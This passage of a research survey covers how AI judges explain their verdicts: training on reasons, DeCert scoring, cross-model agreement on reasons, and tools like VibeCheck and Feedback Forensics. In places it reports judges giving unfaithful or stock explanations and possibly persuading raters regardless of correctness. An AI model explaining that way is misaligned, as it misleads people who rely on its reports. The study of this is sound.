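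With the combined reward, the model matched 37% of human reasons, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. But most of the improvement was limited to material like the training data. On the creative-writing comparisons, the share of human reasons matched rose only from 24% to 25%, although training on verdicts alone had lowered it to 17%.

This method needs people to write out their reasons, which is expensive. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes DeCert, a method that needs only the correct verdict. DeCert treats an explanation as an argument and uses other models to score three aspects of it from 0 to 1.

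- **Soundness** is whether the claims are true of the responses and follow from one another. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
- **Coverage** is whether the explanation deals with the important differences. A separate model lists up to six of these from the request and the responses, without seeing the explanation.
- **Decision support** is whether the points established are enough to justify the verdict.

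The third score is the least obvious. Each criterion has a weight, and for general questions the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. DeCert assumes the worst about any criterion that the explanation leaves open. Suppose a judge chooses response A and shows that A is clearly better on correctness and completeness, but establishes nothing about the other two. The worst case is that B is clearly better on both of those, so the margin for A is:

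(0.30 + 0.25) − (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.10

The margin is positive, so the verdict would hold however the missing criteria turned out. If the judge had shown only that A is more correct, the margin would be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and the explanation would not be enough to justify the verdict. DeCert converts the margin to a score by adding 1 and dividing by 2, which gives 0.55 for the first margin and 0.30 for the second.

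The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. An explanation with 0.9 for soundness, 0.8 for coverage and 0.1 for decision support gets 0.42, compared with 0.60 under a simple average. Listing many true facts therefore can't make up for a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

To train a judge, Sun and colleagues use two models to produce a total of eight judgments of each comparison. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, the judge learns to prefer a well-argued correct judgment to an incorrect one. If all eight are right, the verdicts give no basis for preferring one judgment to another, so the judge learns to prefer the best-argued judgment to the worst.

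Both methods made verdicts more accurate than training on verdicts alone did. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content when the style varies:

| Method | Model | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, verdicts and reasons | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons | Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Human reasons | Qwen3-30B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
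| DeCert | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| DeCert | Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the models differ in size and the DeCert figures for JudgeBench count a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. The gains over verdict-only training are mostly between 2 and 4 percentage points, but are larger for human reasons on JudgeBench. It is unknown whether a frontier model would gain as much.

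Wang and colleagues also used their judge to train a chatbot. On creative-writing prompts, the chatbot scored 69% when its judge had learned from reasons and 62% when its judge had learned from verdicts alone. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance.

DeCert improved the explanations by measures other than its own. Conclusions that did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% of reasons to 3.3%. Vague claims that one response was more correct fell less, from 35% to 25%. The trained judge also matched human reasons better, although it had seen none in training. Its average precision rose from 0.21 to 0.26, and most of that gain came from the training pairs in which both verdicts were correct.

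In another test, Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs so that an important point changed, then checked whether the explanation changed with it. The Llama model updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. It repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34% of cases before and 11% after. This shows that the trained judge's explanations reflect the contents of the responses better, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

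### Whether judges who agree give the same reasons

Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because their errors are correlated. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. Judges that agree may not have noticed the same thing, so knowing whether they gave the same reasons would help a reader decide whether their explanations amount to one argument or several.

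The most detailed evidence on current models comes from a different task, detecting AI authorship. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas in a text and written its prose. The models did not compare responses or express a preference, but they had to explain their answers in a form that makes comparison easy. Each model listed its observations with quotations, said whether each one pointed to a person or an AI and why, and named the deciding factor.

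The researchers compared explanations from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon on about 2,850 texts, using four measures:

- **Verdict** is the share of texts on which both models gave the same answer.
- **Evidence** is how far their observations overlap. If two explanations share six points, and one has two further points and the other has one, the score is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80.
- **Interpretation** is the share of those common points that both models took to favour the same answer for the same reason.
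- **Decisive factor** is the overlap between the points that each model said had settled the question.

| Models compared | Question | Verdict | Evidence | Interpretation | Decisive factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Argon | Ideas | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sol | Ideas | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Argon and Sol | Ideas | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Opus 5.5 and Argon | Prose | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
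| Opus 5.5 and Sol | Prose | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Argon and Sol | Prose | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The models almost always agreed on the verdict and mostly cited the same evidence, but they agreed much less about which evidence was decisive. When judging ideas, they also disagreed more often about what the evidence meant. For 24% to 37% of the points they had in common, they drew different conclusions or gave different reasons.

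The overlap in evidence may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for every major feature of the text. Two thorough lists about one short text will have a lot in common. The prompt is less likely to produce agreement on the decisive factor, because each model has to pick one. But the study doesn't report how often one model names the same decisive factor when it explains the same text twice. If that figure were also about 0.6, switching models would change the decisive factor no more often than rerunning the same model.

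Claude Opus 5.5 did the matching, although its own explanations were among those compared. Two people checked its work on up to 32 texts and largely agreed with it, but they only reviewed the groupings it proposed instead of making their own.

Opus 5.5 and Sol were right about 95% of the time on prose and 90% on ideas, so most of their explanations were for correct answers. Choosing between two good chatbot responses depends more on taste, so judges may agree less. Still, the figures suggest that a researcher who reports only how often judges reach the same verdict will miss most of their disagreement.

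Some reasons can also be a sign that a verdict is doubtful, even when they didn't cause it. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it came before language models existed. For texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas, it was right about the prose 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it made this argument. Yet its verdicts seldom depended on the dates. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated texts, Opus 5.5 changed at most four verdicts on either question, no more than when it saw the same texts twice.

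### Correction or persuasion

Most people who read a judge's explanation have no list of expert reasons to compare it with. Neither did the raters who disagreed with GPT-4 in the study by Zheng and colleagues. They called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their choice in only 34%, so in at least 41% of cases a rater found the judgment reasonable but not convincing enough to change their choice.

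Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. For example, a rater who missed an arithmetic error could recognise it once GPT-4 pointed it out. Alternatively, the raters may have deferred to GPT-4 because it writes persuasively, whether or not it was right.

Some raters might also have changed their minds without reading an explanation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pairs again after three days changed 32% of their choices. That study was small and used different questions, but 32% is close enough to 34% that the explanations may have had little effect.

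An experiment could separate these readings by using pairs with a known answer. Suppose there are 100 cases in which a rater and the judge pick opposite responses, and the judge is right in 60. All three of the following outcomes have raters switching 34% of the time:

| What the explanations do | Switches when the judge is right | Switches when the judge is wrong | Raters right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
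| Help raters recognise good verdicts | 30 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 66 |
| Persuade regardless of quality | 20 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 46 |
| Persuade more when the judge is wrong | 18 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 42 |

The raters start with 40 right answers and improve in every row, even the one in which bad explanations persuade them more than good ones. They improve because the judge is right more often than they are in these cases. An overall improvement therefore doesn't show that explanations help people tell good verdicts from bad ones. To test that, the researcher has to report the two switching rates separately.

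The experiment would also need two comparison groups. One would see the judge's verdict without an explanation, to measure how often people simply defer to the judge. The other would just be asked again, to measure how often people change their minds anyway. Researchers could also have the judge argue for the response it rejected. If that explanation persuaded as many people as the original, the persuasiveness of the judge's explanations would have little to do with the merits of the responses. GPT-4's two explanations of the etiquette answers, written for opposite verdicts, could be used for this test.

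There is some evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes. On questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, people recovered from an AI's errors 47.5% of the time when they saw its explanation and 27.5% of the time when they saw only its prediction. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, so readers can sometimes detect a wrong answer by finding a faulty step in the explanation. They can check GPT-4's bookshop explanation in the same way, since 100, 90 and 90 do not add up to 295. A claim that one response is "more insightful" is much harder to check. The LSAT figures also cover only cases where the AI was wrong, so the improvement could come from explanations making people doubt every answer more, which would also lead them to reject more correct answers.

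Models can misjudge arguments too. Plausible explanations have misled multimodal judges, which assess images as well as text. Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4, using a puzzle in which oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas. The question was whether bananas cost more than both. Two chatbots wrongly answered no, each with an argument. GPT-4 rated both answers accurate and preferred the one that explained the supposed contradiction more clearly. Given the puzzle without their answers, it correctly answered yes.

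Even when GPT-4 had to solve a problem before judging the answers, its own solution often contained exactly the same mistake as an answer it had been shown. A model that checks another model's explanation may adopt its errors in the same way if it reads the explanation first. It is safer to have the checker work out the answer without seeing the explanation, as DeCert does when it lists the important differences.

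### Checking the reason as well as the verdict

Evaluators should score a judge's reason separately from its verdict, at least when the judge's task is to find faults. A judge can correctly reject a text because of a fault that isn't there, and scoring only the verdict would count this as a success. Netflix checks whether a judge that rejected a text did so for the right reason. The RankJudge test of planted flaws applies the same principle.

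A developer can make a similar check on a small scale. Before seeing the judge's explanations, a person writes down the main fault in each of, say, 100 responses that people rejected. Suppose the judge correctly rejects 90 of them but identifies the right fault in only 60. A third of its correct rejections then come with the wrong reason, and someone who used those explanations to repair the chatbot would spend a third of the effort on the wrong problem.

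## Turning many explanations into a tested description of two chatbots

Comparing two chatbots on a few hundred prompts also produces a few hundred explanations from the judge. Researchers often group the recurring reasons and report that one chatbot is, say, warmer and the other more thorough. This description can help a user choose between them in a way that a win rate can't. But the explanations may be neither faithful nor sound, so the description needs testing.

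### Counting reasons

To count reasons, a researcher splits each explanation into separate points, sorts them into themes and notes which chatbot each point favours. A language model can do most of the sorting.

Suppose a judge compares chatbots X and Y on 200 prompts, picks a winner every time, and often praises the winner as "more detailed". X wins 150 comparisons, and 90 of those explanations use the phrase. Y wins 50, and 30 of those explanations use it. The judge uses the phrase for 60% of each chatbot's wins, so it calls X more detailed three times as often as Y only because X wins three times as often.

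The tally accurately records what the judge wrote, but it is only a hypothesis that X's responses contain more detail and that detail decided the verdicts. The judge might call almost any winner "more detailed", as GPT-4 did with both etiquette answers, and its explanations can omit the real reasons for its verdicts. The researcher can test the hypothesis by measurement, prediction and editing.

### Testing one reason in three ways

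People who can't see the verdicts or explanations count the separate, relevant facts in each response. If the winner has more facts in only 62 of the 120 pairs where the judge praised its detail, about half, the praise is little more than a stock compliment. If the winner has more facts in 102 of them (85%), the judge's claim is usually true. Even then, if the winner also has more facts in 68 of the other 80 pairs (85%), the praise doesn't help identify the pairs in which the winner was more detailed. The same counts show which chatbot generally gives more detail, regardless of the verdicts.

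For the prediction, the researcher takes 200 new pairs and guesses that the more detailed response will win. The pairs have to be new because anyone who searches one set of pairs for patterns will find some coincidences. Suppose the results are:

| | Pairs | Judge chose X | Judge chose Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X more detailed | 140 | 110 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Y more detailed | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The guess is right on 150 pairs (75%), while always guessing X would be right on 130 (65%). So detail helps predict the verdict even when you know which chatbot usually wins. If the judge had chosen X in 65% of the pairs in both rows, detail would add nothing, even though the guess would still be right 56% of the time.

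Even if detail predicts the judge's verdicts, it may not cause them. The judge may be choosing the more detailed responses because they are also more accurate.

Testing whether a judge's stated reason affected its verdict requires editing the responses. The researcher takes 100 pairs in which the judge praised the winner's detail, removes the extra facts from the winner, changes nothing else, and has the judge compare each pair again in both orders. As controls, the researcher also repeats the original comparisons, to see how often verdicts change on their own, and runs a version that cuts the same number of words of filler instead, to see the effect of making a response shorter. Suppose the original winner wins again in 96 of the plain repeats, 90 of the comparisons with less filler and 52 of those with less detail. It won 38 fewer times with less detail than with less filler, so detail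 affected many of these verdicts. If it had still won 88 times with less detail, then detail would rarely have determined the verdict, even though the judge gave it as a reason.

Changing only the detail is hard, because deleting a fact can also make a response less accurate or coherent. The researcher can check for this by adding true, relevant facts to the losing response and seeing whether it starts to win. Making the same edits to pairs whose explanations don't mention detail would show whether verdicts depend more on detail when the explanation mentions it. These tests cover only one judge. To find out whether people prefer X for its detail, the researcher would have to show them the edited pairs.

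The results can combine in several ways:

| Winners have more detail | Detail predicts new verdicts | Removing detail changes verdicts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Detail helps responses win with this judge |
| Yes | Yes | No | Something that accompanies detail, such as accuracy, may decide |
| No | No | Yes | The judge responds to detail, but other differences outweigh it in these pairs |
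| No | No | No | "More detailed" is a stock phrase |

### VibeCheck

An early system automated the measurement and prediction, but not the editing. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, start from the chatbots' answers instead of judges' explanations. They call a dimension on which two answers can differ, such as formal to friendly, a "vibe". The system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the two chatbots' answers to 20 prompts, in batches of five, and proposes differences between them. The system keeps the differences that come up most often.
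2. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, decide which answer in each of a separate set of pairs is higher on each dimension. Both follow the swap rule.
3. The system drops any dimension on which the judges' agreement has a kappa below 0.2. It also drops those that barely separate the chatbots. If one chatbot is friendlier in 40% of pairs and the other in 10%, the separability score for friendliness is 0.30. The cut-off is 0.05.
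4. A statistical model uses the remaining scores to predict which chatbot wrote each answer in new pairs. Another predicts which answer people preferred.
5. GPT-4o examines the pairs whose authors the model got wrong and proposes further dimensions. The system usually runs for three rounds.

Dunlap and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Using dimensions like these, it was possible to identify a response's author 80% of the time and predict the user's vote 61% of the time. With a general list of ten dimensions written by GPT-4o, the figures were 72% for authorship and 61% for votes. Searching for differences between the chatbots therefore made it easier to tell them apart, but didn't help predict which one people would prefer.

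A prediction rate should also be compared with the win rate, as in the invented example. On mathematics problems that both chatbots had solved correctly, two model judges, one of them GPT-4o itself, preferred GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 405B in 76% of comparisons. The dimensions predicted 73% of these verdicts. If the test pairs had the same split, always guessing GPT-4o would have done slightly better.

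The system can also miss differences or count one several times. An earlier study drew ten observations from 200 people's comparisons of ChatGPT and human answers. VibeCheck found most of them, but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it keeps strictly to the question. Three of VibeCheck's top ten dimensions (longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers) matched a single human observation. Anyone who counts reasons can likewise mistake synonyms for separate reasons.

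Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a dimension from other qualities that occur with it. For example, an answer may seem more engaging because it is accurate. Running the method again can also produce different dimensions.

### Report Cards and VERBA

Researchers can also test a description by giving it to a reader who has to use it. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a model's answers on one topic in small batches and build up a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Llama 3.1 405B then received the summaries of two models, along with both models' answers to the same three questions. It had to match each summary to the right answers, so guessing would succeed half the time.

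Across nine models, the matches were right 62% to 75% of the time on school and college subjects. A simple rule that used only the models' scores, and assumed the higher-scoring model had given the better answers, was right 61% to 72% of the time. The summaries were never more than three percentage points more accurate than this rule, so most of their success could come from conveying which model was stronger.

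On two sets of questions about AI risk, a few sample answers from each model worked better than its summary for matching answers to models (90% and 95%, against 74% and 80%). Samples show a model's stock phrases, which are deliberately left out of the summaries. When the researchers removed such features from the answers to be matched, the summaries worked better than the samples.

The reader in this test was a language model. Eighteen volunteers rated excerpts from the summaries for relevance, informativeness and clarity, and gave average scores above 4 out of 5. Those ratings don't show whether a person could use a summary to recognise a model's answers.

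*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses a different task, in which a reader has to predict a model's outputs. It compares small classifiers trained on tables of data, such as records of blood donors, so its figures don't carry over to chatbots. A language model received a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and described how the two differed. Another model then received the description, some new inputs and one classifier's outputs, and had to predict the other classifier's outputs.

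The best descriptions allowed about 80% accuracy, or 90% when the describing model also saw the rules inside the classifiers, which here were decision trees. The 80% is at most a small improvement over having no description. These classifiers disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs, so a reader who just copied the outputs provided would be right 75% to 80% of the time.

Accuracy on the inputs where the classifiers disagree is more informative, because copying always fails there. Predictions based on Gemini 2.0 Flash's descriptions of decision trees for the blood-donor data were right on 70% of those inputs and 83% of the rest. A similar test for chatbots should report separately how well a description predicts behaviour on prompts where the two chatbots differ.

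### Checking that a difference is real

A good method should find nothing when two chatbots hardly differ. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* with this in mind. They criticise VibeCheck and Report Cards for weak statistical testing and for not controlling the prompts, although VibeCheck does compare answers to the same prompt.

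The method compares a model before and after a change, such as further training. It groups similar prompts, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference between the two versions. Another model then sees the proposed difference and a new response, without knowing which version wrote it, and scores which version the response fits better. A difference passes if these scores separate the two versions, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

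To check that the method finds real differences, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, then looked for the persona in its responses to prompts on other subjects. They ran the method four times for each persona. Every run recovered the persona from at least one group of prompts, and on average the runs recovered it from 65% of the groups.

They also tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual text, about 10 of 50 passed, and those described more incomplete, vague and incorrect answers. The effect was weak. The scores would correctly order a pair of responses, one from each version, about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

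A proposed difference can pass the test without being accurate in every part. Many proposals combine several traits, such as contradictions, digressions and a readiness to endorse harmful statements, and the scoring model may rely on only one of them. Pope and colleagues say that a validated difference does not necessarily identify what causes the models to differ.

### Extracting principles from preferences

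Other recent methods start from preference data and look for the traits that distinguish winners from losers. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, keep apart two questions that a tally of reasons mixes together: which traits a chatbot shows, and which traits voters favour. A language model marks which response in each pair has more of a trait. The researchers then compare those marks with the responses' authors for the first question and with the votes for the second. Their measure is:

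strength = Cohen's kappa × share of pairs in which the trait differs

Suppose one response is friendlier in 60% of pairs, and the friendlier response wins 70% of those. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.40 and the strength is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. On Chatbot Arena data, the strength was 0.17 for more structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness and −0.09 for conciseness.

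The same measure can describe a judge. In a dataset with several kinds of rater, the strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for two experts, 0.37 for two non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish what caused the votes.

The value of a trait also varies between datasets. Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while annotators in two other datasets prefer responses without them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* uses related techniques to find what drives LLM judges' verdicts without starting from a list of suspected biases.

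Even a good list of principles leaves open what to do when they conflict. If X is more detailed and Y more concise, "prefer detail" and "prefer concision" don't settle the verdict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers had language models extract principles from three sets of human preferences, then used the principles to predict new preferences in two ways. In the first, a model saw the whole list and gave a verdict. In the second, a model applied each principle separately, and the majority vote became the verdict.

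The first way was right 64.5% of the time and the second 60.7%, but they agreed on only 73% of pairs. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78%. Models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a model given the whole list fills gaps in it with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy doesn't come from the principles.

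In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model writes reasons for choosing each option, not only the winner. It then condenses the reasons into named dimensions and scores the options on each one. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these dimensions predicted new choices better than random dimensions did.

The researchers did not repeat that experiment with chatbot responses. For those responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in a numerical representation of the text, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains. That representation includes many differences no reader would care about, so the 6% figure doesn't mean that the dimensions explain 6% of preferences. It does suggest that a short list of reasons leaves out most of the ways two responses differ.

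A description can also match a judge's behaviour without helping people to predict it. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) combined explanations of single decisions into general rules for two judges that label prompts as harmful or harmless. According to one explanation, a judge labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful because of the cutting, despite the cooking context. The rules reproduced 57% to 98% of the judges' decisions, depending on the judge and the dataset.

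Eighteen people then each used one of two sets of rules to predict a judge's decisions on ten prompts. Those with the new rules were right 60% of the time, and those with rules from an older method 58%. No group worked without rules, so the experiment can't show whether either set helped. On the same dataset, the new rules reproduced only 74% of one judge's decisions and 60% of the other's, so people following them had little chance of doing much better.
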